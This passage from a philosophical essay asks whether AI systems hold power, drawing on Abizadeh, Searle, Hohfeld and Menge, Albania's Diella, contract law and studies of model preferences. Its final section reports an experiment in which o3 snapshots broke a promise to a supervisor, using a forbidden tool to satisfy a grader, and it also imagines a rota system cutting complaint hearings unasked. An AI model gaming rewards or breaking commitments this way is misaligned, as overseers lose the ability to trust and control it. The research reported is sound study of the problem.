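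Lukes and Haglund accept the warning but reject the term "systematic luck". The word "luck" implies chance or fate, and neither explains why the same people keep winning. Scandinavian countries distribute income and welfare differently from other capitalist countries, which suggests that political choices determine how much power capitalists have. Dowding says some groups are simply bad at organising, but weak legal protection in the United States lets companies make it hard for their workers to organise.

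In a more precise reply, Abizadeh distinguishes power from luck by asking whether the outcome would change if the person's preferences changed. If a neighbour happens to splash water on your parched garden, you are lucky. You are also lucky if you have a water system that will run for your whole life without repairs. Its benefit is systematic, but the pipes would still bring water if you came to prefer kombucha. The godfather has power because his men would do something else if he wanted something else.

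The test gives a less convincing result in another of Abizadeh's examples, in which the owner of a small business has family reasons that keep him from leaving town. The government keeps business taxes low because hundreds of other owners would move if it didn't. Nothing about this owner influences the government. But if small firms came to need better-educated workers, all the owners, including him, would want higher taxes to pay for schools, and the government would raise taxes. Abizadeh says he has structural power because the outcome varies with what he wants. Yet taxes would stay the same if he alone changed his mind, so it seems more accurate to say that the mobile owners have the power and that he is lucky to resemble them. The godfather has power even by this stricter standard, because his men would follow him if he alone changed his mind.

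The dispute affects how to read the warehouse figures. Suppose 8 of the 20 workers who come in without being on the list do so because they have gathered that the employer likes volunteers. Under Barry's definition, those 8 are part of the employer's luck. Under Abizadeh's, they are evidence of her power, provided they would stay at home if she came to prefer rested staff. The other 12, who have swapped shifts or want the money, are part of her luck under both definitions.

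### Writing for the machine

Job applicants often try to guess what a hiring program rewards and change their applications, or even their lives, to suit it, though no one orders them to. Whether this shows elicitory power, and whose, depends on what would have to change for their behaviour to change. Three invented cases illustrate this.

In the first, an employer wants people with forklift licences and has the program favour them. Unemployed people hear about this and pay for the licence before there is any vacancy. If the employer wanted first-aid certificates instead, they would soon take first-aid courses. The employer gets what she wants much as the godfather does.

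In the second case, applicants falsely believe that the program rejects any CV laid out in two columns. Nobody at the employer or the vendor cares about columns, but thousands of people reformat their CVs, and they would continue until the rumour died even if the employer's wishes changed. Nobody has elicitory power over the reformatting. If this is power at all, it belongs to the structure, which here consists largely of what applicants expect.

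The third case is harder. The program has learned from past hires to give extra points to people who mention rowing. No one chose this and the employer hasn't noticed, but applicants have, and some of them take up rowing. Their behaviour follows the program's scoring rule rather than the employer's wishes, and if the rule came to favour chess, they would take up chess. If the rule were a preference, the program would be in the same position as the old godfather, whose men serve him while he lies in bed. But Abizadeh's account covers only agents that favour some outcomes over others, and a rule that adds points for rowing is not obviously a preference for more people to row.

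### Where an AI system fits

AI systems can enter this scheme in at least three ways. First, they can be part of a structure, like a rule or a price. Airoldi (2024), in *Teorie e dimensioni del potere algoritmico, tra agency e dominio*, describes a "networked" view that grew out of Latour's work, in which an algorithm never holds power alone. Latour gives the example of the heavy metal weights that hotels attached to room keys, which made guests more likely to return the keys. Rota software that every warehouse in town uses is like these weights, or the going wage, because workers plan around it.

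An AI system can also occupy a position. The Stanford Encyclopedia takes from the economist Yanis Varoufakis the term "algo-bosses" for programs that set workloads and cut the hours of workers who miss their targets, or dismiss them. Such a program does the job of a human shift manager, and payroll and security act on its decisions as they did on the manager's. Airoldi's second view, the "cultural" one, suits this case better. Systems that learn from data pick up patterns from human culture and make decisions that nobody can trace back to a developer's choice. On financial markets, trading algorithms interact without human supervision.

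A human manager's power also comes with her post. It depends on something outside her, as the key's power to open a door depends on the lock, but it is still hers. So anyone who denies that the program has such power needs a reason other than this dependence, for example that a program is not an agent and so can't hold a post in the sense that a manager does.

People who shape structures may also use the system as an instrument. A vendor that sells the same rota program to every warehouse in town can set a default of two hours' notice for a shift, which then works almost like a local law. In Abizadeh's terms, the vendor has structuring power. Airoldi warns that treating learning systems as autonomous agents can obscure who is accountable for them. In this case, workers may resent the program when they could ask the vendor to change the default.

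A single program can fit all three descriptions. Which one matters most to a worker may become clear only when she objects to something. If the program is like a manager, there should be someone above it who can overrule it, but if it is like a market, she may only be able to adapt. William Clare Roberts, who finds a theory of impersonal domination in Marx, stresses that people can compete within a market by selling something better or cheaper, but that this only keeps the market going. Likewise, an applicant who outdoes the others at meeting a hiring program's criteria only keeps that system going.

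### Whether workers can contest the decisions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, workers managed by algorithms typically have no way to contest the program's decisions. Recent surveys provide mostly indirect evidence on this.

Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, and the European Labour Authority surveyed 3,830 people in 15 EU countries who do platform work entirely online, such as programming or teaching. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) reports that 78% of them have their time tracked, 67% have their messages monitored and 53% have their screens or keystrokes recorded. It classes 43% as working under "comprehensive control", which combines heavy surveillance with rankings, little choice of tasks and penalties for poor performance. Only 14% worked under low control. More than half of the software developers were under comprehensive control, so it is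 not confined to routine work.

About a third of the respondents faced no penalties for poor performance, and more than 40% worked under a warning system. Between 20% and 27% worked for platforms that immediately suspend or remove people whose work falls below a threshold. These figures measure how exposed workers are to penalties, but not how many challenged a decision or got one overturned. The EU's Platform Work Directive gives them a right to human review and appeal of automated decisions about their accounts, pay and conditions. That right helps only those who know they have it, and Eurofound's *Online platform work in the European Union* found that awareness of work-related rights was uneven.

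Workers in ordinary jobs may not know that there is anything to contest. In UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management*, a survey by a European federation of service unions, 34% of respondents did not know whether their employer used algorithmic management tools. Most of the respondents worked in computing and telecommunications, where one might expect people to be better informed. Still, generalising from platforms to all workplaces would be a mistake. A representative survey by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, carried out across all 27 member states in 2024 and 2025, found that algorithmic management was significant but less common than digital monitoring.

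An American survey comes closer to the question of whether workers have a say. For Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), researchers at a Washington think tank surveyed nearly 1,500 union members in 2025. They counted how many of six kinds of provision on automated management and surveillance each member's contract contained. They also asked the members how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that they had meaningful input into how technology is used. Each additional provision went with a score 0.31 points higher, or 0.21 points after the researchers allowed for demographics, sector and union. If each provision adds the same amount, then members with all six would score higher than otherwise similar members with none by

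6 × 0.21 = 1.26 points.

That is a large difference on a five-point scale, but the contracts may not have caused it. A union strong enough to win these provisions may also give its members a voice in other ways, and members who follow union business closely may report both more provisions and more input. A worker with a say in how her employer uses technology may also still be unable to get a cut in her hours reversed. But if the contracts do make a difference, the same rota program has less power over a worker in a warehouse with a strong contract than over her sister in the warehouse next door, which lacks one.

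## Power as a status that other people confer

Some philosophers think that much of the power in society exists because other people accept it. A judge or a shift manager, for example, would lose certain powers if enough people stopped accepting that she had them. Similarly, a union contract limits what rota software can do to a worker only if managers, arbitrators and courts treat the contract as binding.

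### Counting as an official

The best-known account comes from the American philosopher John Searle. He held that people create social facts by accepting that one thing counts as another, such as printed paper counting as money. In one of his examples, a tribe builds a wall around its territory. At first the wall keeps strangers out because they can't climb it. Over time it crumbles to a line of stones that anyone could step over, but it may still keep people out if they all accept it as a boundary.

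The stones now work through rights and duties, which Searle called *deontic powers* when they exist because people collectively accept them. The US president's powers to veto acts of Congress and command the armed forces are examples. As Menge explains, Searle thought such powers give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they want. A civil servant who dislikes an order still has a reason to carry it out, which is that the president gave it.

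Things without minds, such as paper and stones, can have a status, so software could too. But a banknote's status gives rights to the person holding it, not to the note. Likewise, if people accept a program's output as a decision, that may give rights only to whoever runs the program.

Lawyers use a narrower notion of power. In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld defined a *legal power* as, roughly, the ability to change legal relations by one's own act. If Alice posts Bob a letter offering to sell him her land for $10,000, Bob gains a legal power when the letter arrives. By accepting, he can put Alice under a duty to hand over the land and himself under a duty to pay. Hohfeld distinguished this power from the physical ability to do the act and from permission to do it. For example, a shop assistant whose manager has forbidden discounts may still have the legal power to bind the shop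 by agreeing to one, if the customer has no way of knowing about the ban.

Hannah Arendt, in *On Violence* (1970), also traced power to other people's support, but she denied that any individual can have it. For her, power is people's ability "to act in concert". It belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group holds together. When people say that someone is in power, they mean that a group has empowered that person to act in its name. She used the word "strength" for what an individual has alone, and she distinguished both power and strength from violence, which relies on implements.

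On Arendt's account, neither the warehouse employer nor her software could hold power alone. An AI system could at most act in a group's name. Even a tyrant needs police and informers who are willing to serve him, but Arendt saw that machines might remove that need. Robot soldiers, she wrote, might let one man destroy anyone he liked by pushing a button. In Arendt's terms, he would have a means of violence that no longer depended on power, but he would not have gained any power himself.

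### When people dislike what they have accepted

Suppose a harbour master whom all the local fishermen accept closes the harbour in the best week of the season. Searle can say that the fishermen have a duty to stay ashore, which they accepted when they accepted his office. Menge objects that this assumes they will go on accepting the office once it costs them money, and that their continued acceptance is what most needs explaining.

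Searle suggested that many institutions tend to be in everybody's interest, but he conceded that this answer is not persuasive for power, because people can use power against those who accept it. He also said that people can accept an institution without approving of it, by grudgingly acknowledging that they are helpless to do anything about it. Menge replies that Searle doesn't explain how mere acknowledgement could create an institution with power over people. The reply seems right, because if the fishermen are already helpless, something other than their acknowledgement must have made them so.

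Talk of acceptance can also hide coercion. The philosopher Charles Mills criticised John Rawls for starting his theory of justice from a picture of society as a cooperative venture, because that picture leaves out conquest and white racial domination. Menge reads the claim that society is cooperative as partly a disguised demand that people keep cooperating. An employer who tells the night shift that "we have all accepted the new system" may be making the same kind of demand.

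Wartenberg's idea of a social alignment, which makes power depend on third parties, has the opposite difficulty. He stresses that powerful people must keep renewing the support of these third parties, but he doesn't explain why their power usually feels so solid. If a boss's staff followed her instructions only when they felt generous, nobody would say she had power over them. A good theory has to explain how power can depend on everyone's cooperation and still overcome any one person's resistance.

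### Hobbes's sovereign

Menge finds the explanation in *Leviathan*, where Hobbes imagines people living without a ruler. None of them is strong or clever enough to keep all the others in order alone, so a ruler's power would have to consist of other people's support. But people will cooperate only if they are confident that others will too, and Hobbes thinks only a ruler who can punish defectors can give them that confidence. The ruler therefore depends on cooperation that only a ruler can secure. A promise to obey doesn't break the circle, because people cannot literally hand over their strength and can always withdraw their support.

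Hobbes's way out is representation. A crowd cannot act as one, but somebody can speak and decide on its behalf, as a lawyer does for a client, and Hobbes holds that having a single representative is what makes the crowd one person. It is not obvious how describing a crowd as united could unite it. Menge's answer is that people act as if it were united already:

1. The sovereign gives an order and claims to have both the right to be obeyed and the means to enforce it.
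2. Her subjects comply, and help her against those who don't, as if she had those means whatever any of them did.
3. Because enough of them do this, she really can punish disobedience.
4. Each subject now has a prudent reason to comply, and by complying he helps to keep her able to punish.

Her subjects believe, or act as though they believed, that they obey her because she has power, but her power consists largely of their obedience. Menge compares this to the philosopher Louis Althusser's example of a police officer who shouts "Hey, you!" in the street. A passer-by who turns round treats himself as already subject to the officer's authority, and so helps to maintain it.

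Menge calls this pretence, but it doesn't require anyone to believe anything false. A shopkeeper may worry about a financial crisis and still accept banknotes as if their value were guaranteed. When millions of people do the same, the notes usually do keep their value. The power is also real, since a policeman can actually arrest someone. It is fictional only in the sense that it lasts because people act as if it would last whatever they did.

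The people who confer power also have to ignore the chance that everyone else will stop conferring it. Uniforms, titles and official documents help them ignore it. A ruler has to rely on her helpers without seeming to need them. Menge points out that this makes the divine right of kings an odd doctrine to preach. If the king's power came from God, he would not need his subjects' support, and there would be little point in telling them where his power came from.

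The account does not explain how power begins. Menge says he is not offering a way out of Hobbes's state of nature, because pretending makes sense only for someone assured that others will pretend too. Althusser's officer must also already be in a powerful position when he shouts. So the account improves on Searle's mainly by explaining why acceptance lasts. By the time the harbour master closes the harbour, a fisherman who sails anyway can expect the others to help fine him.

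### Obeying a timetable

Could people give an AI system power by treating it as an authority? Imagine 100 farmers who share an irrigation canal. A program posts the times when each farmer may open a sluice gate, but it cannot lock a gate or fine anyone. If too many farmers take water out of turn, the canal will run dry before the last turns. Each farmer therefore keeps to the timetable as long as she expects at least 70 of the other 99 to do so.

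If the 100 farmers all expect 80 others to comply, they all comply, and they will be even more confident the next week. If a rumour that the program is faulty lowers everyone's expectation to 60, nobody complies. The program and its timetable are the same in both cases. The difference comes entirely from what the farmers expect of one another, much as obedience to Hobbes's sovereign would depend on his subjects' expectations of each other.

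But the farmers may be using the timetable without treating the program as an authority, as people might agree to meet under a station clock. A harsh timetable, such as one that gives the farms downstream no water for a week in July, would show whether they are. If those farmers ring the irrigation board to ask whether they have to obey, they are treating the board as the authority. If they let their crops wilt, and their neighbours padlock the gate of the one farmer who takes water anyway, they are treating the program's output as binding in itself.

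Even then, the program might not hold the power. Arendt would say that the power belongs to the farmers acting together. Menge defines power as an *agent's* ability to have a reliable effect on what others do, so his account can explain where the support comes from without settling whether the program is an agent that support can empower. Hobbes thought that a bridge or a hospital could have a representative, whom its owner would authorise to act for it, but he gives no example of such a thing representing people.

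### The minister in the decree

Albania's government has proposed something close to that. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister. He promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible", the German broadcaster DW reported. On 18 September an avatar of a woman in traditional dress told parliament that it was "not here to replace people", according to Fortune (2025).

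The legal documents gave the job to Prime Minister Rama, not to Diella. Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?* carries a statement that the Presidency issued the day after Rama presented Diella to his party. According to the statement, the president appointed only the prime minister that day. Article 2 of the decree, as quoted by DW, gave Rama "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". The cabinet of 16 that the president approved on 15 September did not include Diella. When reporters asked the president whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post, according to CP24 (2025).

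Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* dates the decree to 19 September and quotes it as referring to a virtual ministry rather than a virtual minister. In both versions, the responsibility is Rama's. The quoted clause gives Diella no power, in Hohfeld's sense, to change anyone's legal position.

Under the plans for public tenders, people would also make the final decisions. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, Diella would help draft terms of reference, specify who may bid, set price limits and check that bidders' documents were complete. A human procurement expert would review its recommendations at each stage before they became official.

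In November 2026, fourteen months after the announcement, most of this had not yet happened. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a text on the new model of centralised procurement from the Media and Information Agency, reports Rama's speech at the launch. He said that the government was ready to start building the new electronic system. He also said that firms would no longer have to collect paperwork, because Diella would draw on more than 40 public registers, and that it was "being prepared" to offer solutions for every stage of a tender. The agency's summary adds that humans will still make the decisions. The official account therefore doesn't describe any tender that Diella has decided, or any plan for it to decide one alone.

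Prosecutors have been investigating the state agency that developed Diella. Tirana Times (2025) reported in December that the agency's director and deputy director were under house arrest on suspicion of belonging to a group that manipulated public procurement. By August 2026 nobody had been indicted, and the tenders under investigation did not include Diella's own development (IntelliNews, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, 2026). Even so, the investigation has damaged Diella's appeal, which rested on the idea that a program cannot want a bribe. Diella depends on people who can, and its title of minister draws attention away from them.

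Diella has also figured in a court case, though not as a party. Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that the actor Anila Bisha sued the government over the use of her face and voice for the avatar, to which she says she never consented. The government denies misusing her likeness.

Diella's title therefore has no effect. Searle could point out that Albanians never collectively accepted Diella as a minister. Opposition members banged on their desks during Rama's presentation, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. But their protest probably matters less than what officials do. On Menge's account, pretence creates power only if people act on it. Procurement officers would have to award a road contract because Diella had chosen the bidder, and auditors, banks and the losing firms would have to treat the award as settled. The system might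 then gain influence over tenders even if the president never called it a minister.

### Contracts that no person read

Commercial software is already in the opposite position, because its actions have an effect although it holds no title. In the United States, the main source of law on the subject is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has enacted. Under it, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract by interacting, even if no human knew what they did or reviewed the terms.

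Take the factory's ordering agent from the discussion of ability and ableness, and move the factory to Ohio. One night the agent orders 400 valves at $90 each, and the supplier's software accepts. The factory now owes the supplier

400 × $90 = $36,000,

and the supplier owes the factory 400 valves. Both managers were asleep. The two programs owe nothing, and neither company could sue them, because the law treats the companies as the parties. The Act's official comments explain that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results, since the tool has no will of its own. The drafters did foresee programs that act autonomously and not just automatically, and they suggested that courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

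The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) reached a similar result in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a text that countries may adopt. The parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, the law attributes each action to the person who uses the system to carry it out.

The Model Law also covers unexpected actions by the agent. If the agent mistakenly orders 40,000 valves for $3.6 million, the supplier cannot rely on that order if the factory could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the factory didn't expect it. The test depends on what the factory and the supplier knew or could have foreseen, not on what the agent was "trying" to do.

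When a human purchasing clerk orders valves for a factory, the contract binds the factory and not her, but Hohfeld would still say that she has a legal power, which her employer has granted her. So the ordering agent could not lack a legal power merely because its contracts don't bind it. It lacks one because, under Hohfeld's definition, a legal power belongs to the person whose will has paramount control over the fact that changes the legal relations. Some changes have no such person behind them, as when a flood destroys a rented barn and ends the lease. The agent's order is an exercise of the factory's legal power, or perhaps an event like the flood to which the law attaches consequences, and the agent doesn't hold the power in either case.

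Yet the agent can commit $36,000 of the factory's money overnight, which is more than Diella could do after a year as a minister. Under a theory that equated power with official titles, the purchasing software would have no power, though Diella would. Searle's theory explains the case better, since the order takes effect only because people accept that such messages count as contracts. But it assigns the deontic powers to the factory and the supplier, and leaves out the program's part in choosing what to buy, from whom and at what price.

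A legislature could instead treat the agent as a clerk with authority to bind the factory for up to $50,000. If courts and suppliers accepted this, the agent would gain a legal power without any change to its code, and it would place its next order exactly as before.

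## Whether a holder of power must want something, and which thing the holder would be

A statute could give an ordering agent a legal power even if the agent wanted nothing. Power over people more generally may require the holder to want something. A flooding river can drive villagers from their homes, but nobody thinks it has power over them as their landlord does. One explanation is that the landlord wants something from the villagers, such as rent, and can get it, while the river wants nothing.

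Abizadeh would say that the river has entity power, like anything else that causes changes, but not agent power, which is at its core the capacity to obtain what one might want. If power over people is agent power, then an AI system's effects, however large, are not enough to show that it holds any. One would also have to show that the system favours some outcomes over others, and specify which thing holds the power. The candidates include a file of weights, a running program, a named character, and a company, and some last much longer than others.

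### The almsgiver and the refused leader

A man takes out his wallet to give alms, and a thief who sees it robs him. Morriss used a case like this to distinguish affecting something from bringing it about. Abizadeh adds that the man did not exercise power because he did not favour the robbery. If he had been an undercover police officer trying to catch a known mugger, the same gesture would have been an exercise of power. In another of Abizadeh's examples, an aspiring leader commands people to march and they loudly refuse, so she made them do something, but not what she wanted.

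He draws three tests from such cases:

- *The welcome test.* The holder must favour the outcome. Before the event, the question is whether the outcome would come about if the holder favoured it.
- *The intentional action test.* The outcome must come about by way of something the holder does on purpose.
- *The linkage test.* The holder's favouring of the outcome must help to explain the intention behind the action.

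An agent who exercises power by acting has to pass all three tests. The bedridden godfather, who gets what he wants without acting, has to pass only the welcome test. Someone can also pass the forward-looking version while hating the power. John Stuart Mill deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife, but he still had it, because he would have got his way if he had chosen to use it.

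The linkage test is the least obvious of the three. Abizadeh imagines a film mogul who uses his control over women's careers to coerce them into sex. Women on his sets become deferential to him, which he didn't plan but likes, and years later he goes to prison. His actions caused both the deference and the imprisonment. Abizadeh counts only the deference as an exercise of the mogul's power, because the mogul's liking for it is part of a wider wish to subordinate women, and that wish led him to act.

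### A rota that meets its target

Suppose the vendor has rebuilt the warehouse's automated manager around a language model, so that it can write to workers and arrange shift swaps. The employer tells it to get 60 people onto Friday's night shift. The manager sends messages all week, and on Friday 60 people turn up.

The forward-looking welcome test is easy to run. If the employer changes the target to 40, then 40 people turn up, so the outcome varies with the target. But an oven also reaches whatever temperature the cook sets, and few people would say it favours 200 degrees. So the test's result depends on whether having a target counts as favouring something. Whatever the answer, the test rules out some cases. If the workers respond to the messages by walking out, the system is in the same position as the refused leader. It caused the walkout, but even someone who readily attributes wishes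 to software wouldn't say it got what it wanted.

The system does something when it sends messages. Whether it does so on purpose depends on whether something inside it represents a full shift as the aim and guides the messages accordingly. How it responds when its usual method fails is some evidence. If ten people fall ill and the system finds ten others by a route nobody specified, that looks more like purpose than sending the same 60 messages every Friday.

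The system's training matters under the linkage test. Perhaps training rewarded the model whenever a log showed 60 confirmed names, and the model now aims to get 60 confirmed names into the log. The full warehouse would then be a by-product, and the system would have exercised power in filling it only if it also favoured a full warehouse in some way connected with its reason for acting.

None of this requires the system to have chosen its own goal. Abizadeh describes a devout tyrant whose only aim is to carry out his religious adviser's directives and who doesn't care what happens to his subjects. On Abizadeh's analysis, the tyrant still exercises immense power over them, because he favours acting as he does and favours his actions being effective. A system that took every goal from its employer could qualify as holding power in the same way. But Abizadeh stipulates that the tyrant cares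 about obeying. We don't know whether the rota system favours carrying out its instructions or just carries them out as the oven does.

### When an explanation needs an agent

Functional accounts of agency identify beliefs and desires by their role in a system. List defends one in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024). On this account, a belief is a state that represents how things are, and a desire is a state that represents how things are to be, or ranks different ways they could be. An agent acts towards goals on the basis of such states. These definitions don't refer to feelings, and List treats consciousness as a separate question.

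List tests whether a system is an agent by asking whether we can explain it well by treating it as one, a method he adapts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. For Dennett, any system that passes this test is an agent. List allows for a more cautious reading, in which passing is only evidence of agency, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

For free will, List also requires that the agent have alternatives to choose from and that its own mental states control what it does. These conditions bear on Lazar's view that a computing system very likely has power of its own if, among other things, it could have done otherwise. A deterministic program seems unable to do otherwise, since its exact state at one moment fixes the next. List replies that choices belong to a coarser level of description. If we say only that the system believes six people are free on Friday and wants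 one of them, several next steps are possible, even though a description of every bit in its memory would allow only one.

List defines control similarly. A mental state controls an action if the agent would not have acted without it and would still have acted with it in other similar circumstances. The rota system's goal of filling Friday's shift might meet both conditions. The system would not have sent the messages without that goal, and with it would still have sent messages if the names, wording and time of day had been different. The exact pattern of voltages in the server fails the first condition, because the system would have sent the same messages with a slightly different pattern.

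List does not count a system as an agent if a rule explains its behavior as well as talk of choice does. This excludes a simple chess computer, which maps each position to a move, and a thermostat, which maps each temperature to a setting. It also excludes an old rota program that sorts workers by the date of their last night shift and takes the top 60. The language-model version may be an agent if nobody can explain what it does in practice without mentioning its aims.

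On this view, a program counts as an agent only if attributing aims to it helps predict what it does. Being hard to understand isn't enough, since storms are hard to understand too, and attributing goals to them doesn't improve anyone's predictions.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They identify seven capacities that a system may have more or less of, including representing its surroundings, planning, learning from feedback and acting without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle has a few of them, and so does a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either of them some degree of agency. List would probably put the vacuum cleaner with the thermostat. If Chai and Railton are right, agent power may also come in degrees, and the rota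 system could have some of it, which Abizadeh's pass-or-fail tests don't allow for.

### Caring, and borrowed goals

Many people will feel that the functional account leaves out the main thing, which is caring. On this view, a system wants something only if it cares about it, and pursuing a target isn't the same as caring. A chess program plays to win, but it is no worse off when it loses. The landlord minds if the rent doesn't come, while nothing goes worse for the rota system if half of Friday's shift stays at home.

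Defenders of the functional account can point to companies. An oil company feels nothing when its profits fall, yet people readily say that it wants profits and has power. The example isn't decisive, because the company's shareholders and managers do care when profits fall, and the company may want profits only because they do. But if caring affects behaviour, it should show in how hard a system works for an outcome or what it gives up to get it, and experiments can look for this.

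Another objection is that an AI system's goals are only those of its makers or users. Chai and Railton agree that, for now, operators mostly set the goals, as when a passenger gives a self-driving car a destination, and the system works out the sub-goals and the plan. They add that nothing in the idea of agency requires goals to come from outside, since animals and people revise even their ultimate goals. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom List quotes, concludes from the present arrangement that a self-driving car collaborates with the people who start, supervise and manage it rather than acting on its own. List answers that a system may be an agent only while it is working on a task, like an animal that hibernates in between.

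The devout tyrant is a better answer, because his power doesn't depend on where his goals came from. Everyone gets their first goals from somewhere else, usually biology and parents. The objection would be much weaker if AI systems turned out to pursue things that neither their makers nor their users had asked for.

### What forced choices show

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time, asked which outcome it would prefer, and allowed it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question many times and in both orders, because models, like people, are sensitive to how a question is presented.

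They then tested whether a single ranking could account for the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the chance that the language model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ turns a distance into a probability. If x is 1 unit better than y on average and each has a variance of 0.5, the distance is 1 and the language model should pick x about 84 times in 100.

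Such a ranking predicted larger models' choices more accurately. Larger models also had fewer *cycles*, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, since 2 of the 8 possible patterns of answers are cycles. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of triples. No developer would have asked for some of the rankings. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference if asked directly.

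These results count against the idea that language models answer such questions at random. They are weaker evidence that the models want anything, because the models mostly stated preferences and got nothing by stating them. A dog show judge can rank terriers consistently without wanting any of them. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time, but those answers were still only statements.

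In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that models' preferences are even consistent. They argue that one can fit a ranking to almost any fixed set of choices, and that real values should extend to new cases. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote six variations on each, three with less of whatever made it attractive and three with more, to form a ladder of seven rungs. They compared every rung with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers one of those statements to rung four, it should not prefer rung three, which is less attractive, to that same statement.

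After discarding flawed ladders, they had 100. When they asked models to compare two rungs of the same ladder, the models chose the higher rung 97.3% of the time on average. But when the rungs were compared with the outside statements, a model's preference rose or stayed level at every step up the ladder in only 59.5% of cases. The best result was 80.1%, from Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. Larger models weren't always more coherent, since GPT-5.4 Mini scored 74.3% with reasoning and the full GPT-5.4 only 58.6%. Models did worst on religion and personal freedom, where the people who wrote their training data disagree.

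The test is strict because, with 20 trials for each comparison, one answer that goes the other way can make an otherwise rising curve fail. Ajayi and colleagues also found that most of the results closely fitted a smooth rising curve, and that a statement's rung helped predict choices they had held back from the analysis. So the models seem to respond to how attractive an outcome is, but unevenly. That may be enough to count as wanting, because people respond unevenly too, but it would be an unreliable basis for predicting what a model will favour next.

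### Whether the preferences do any work

A more direct way to test whether a model cares about outcomes is to offer it one it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first obtained rankings from seven models, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, so the stated preferences were consistent. They then gave the models four kinds of writing task, including grant abstracts and translations from Chinese. Each prompt presented the task as a competition and named an outcome that a sponsor would fund if the model's entry won. The outcome was near the top of that model's own ranking for one entry and near the bottom for the other. A panel of other language models compared the two entries without being told which was which.

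Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could have done better. When the prompt stressed that the competition was important and that they must perform well, their entries won 76.8% of the time. Telling a model that it was a "world-class" writer rather than a "skilled" one also helped.

This is the best evidence against treating a model's ranking as a set of desires, since a person who badly wanted the prize would try harder for it. But the models may not have believed in the sponsor, and a conscientious translator might work equally carefully for any charity. Consequences can also evidently affect how well a model works. When winning would have funded something plainly harmful, the entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached, although Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained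 the models to avoid.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from ten providers by having them choose between two tasks and then start on the one they picked. In one experiment, the options were a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures to Celsius. Models chose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models.

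In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most were real questions from the website Quora. The researchers created the others by letting models write whatever they liked and then inventing questions to which such writing would be the answer. Nearly all the models preferred these invented questions to every other kind. They avoided ethical judgments, product recommendations and questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. A model would typically choose its favourite kind of question over its least favourite 97 times in 100.

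Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences, such as a dislike of alphabetising, emergent because the aims of training don't obviously explain them. If they are right, a model's goals are not only its makers' goals. But a preference that nobody intended may still be a side effect of training, and the researchers could not tell where the preferences came from without access to the models as they were before the last stages of training. Models may also prefer free writing simply because they tend to choose whatever leads to text they were already likely to produce. On the Quora questions, 6 of the 20 models strongly favoured either the first option or the second, regardless of what the options were. Wang and colleagues corrected for this in their scores, but a model that usually chooses by position doesn't seem to want either option very much.

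Disliking tedious work is also a modest want, and it could give a rota system some power of its own. For example, the system might shorten the process of hearing workers' complaints because the complaints were repetitive, without anyone at the company having asked for that.

### Pleasing the grader

When companies train a model by reinforcement learning, an automatic *grader* often scores the model's attempts to determine the rewards. A model trained this way might come to aim at what users want, or at what the grader rewards. The two aims produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what users want.

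In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leadership by changing what a model believed about each. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of the same model on them. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party preferred and never showed an AI acting on those preferences.

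Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, although they could not finish the task without it. The researchers did this with snapshots from early and late in the training of OpenAI's o3, in a version without safety training. The figures give the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
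|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot favored the grader in both conditions. On questions of coding style, where it hardly matters whose preference is followed, the grader's influence also grew during training, while the relative influence of other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less.

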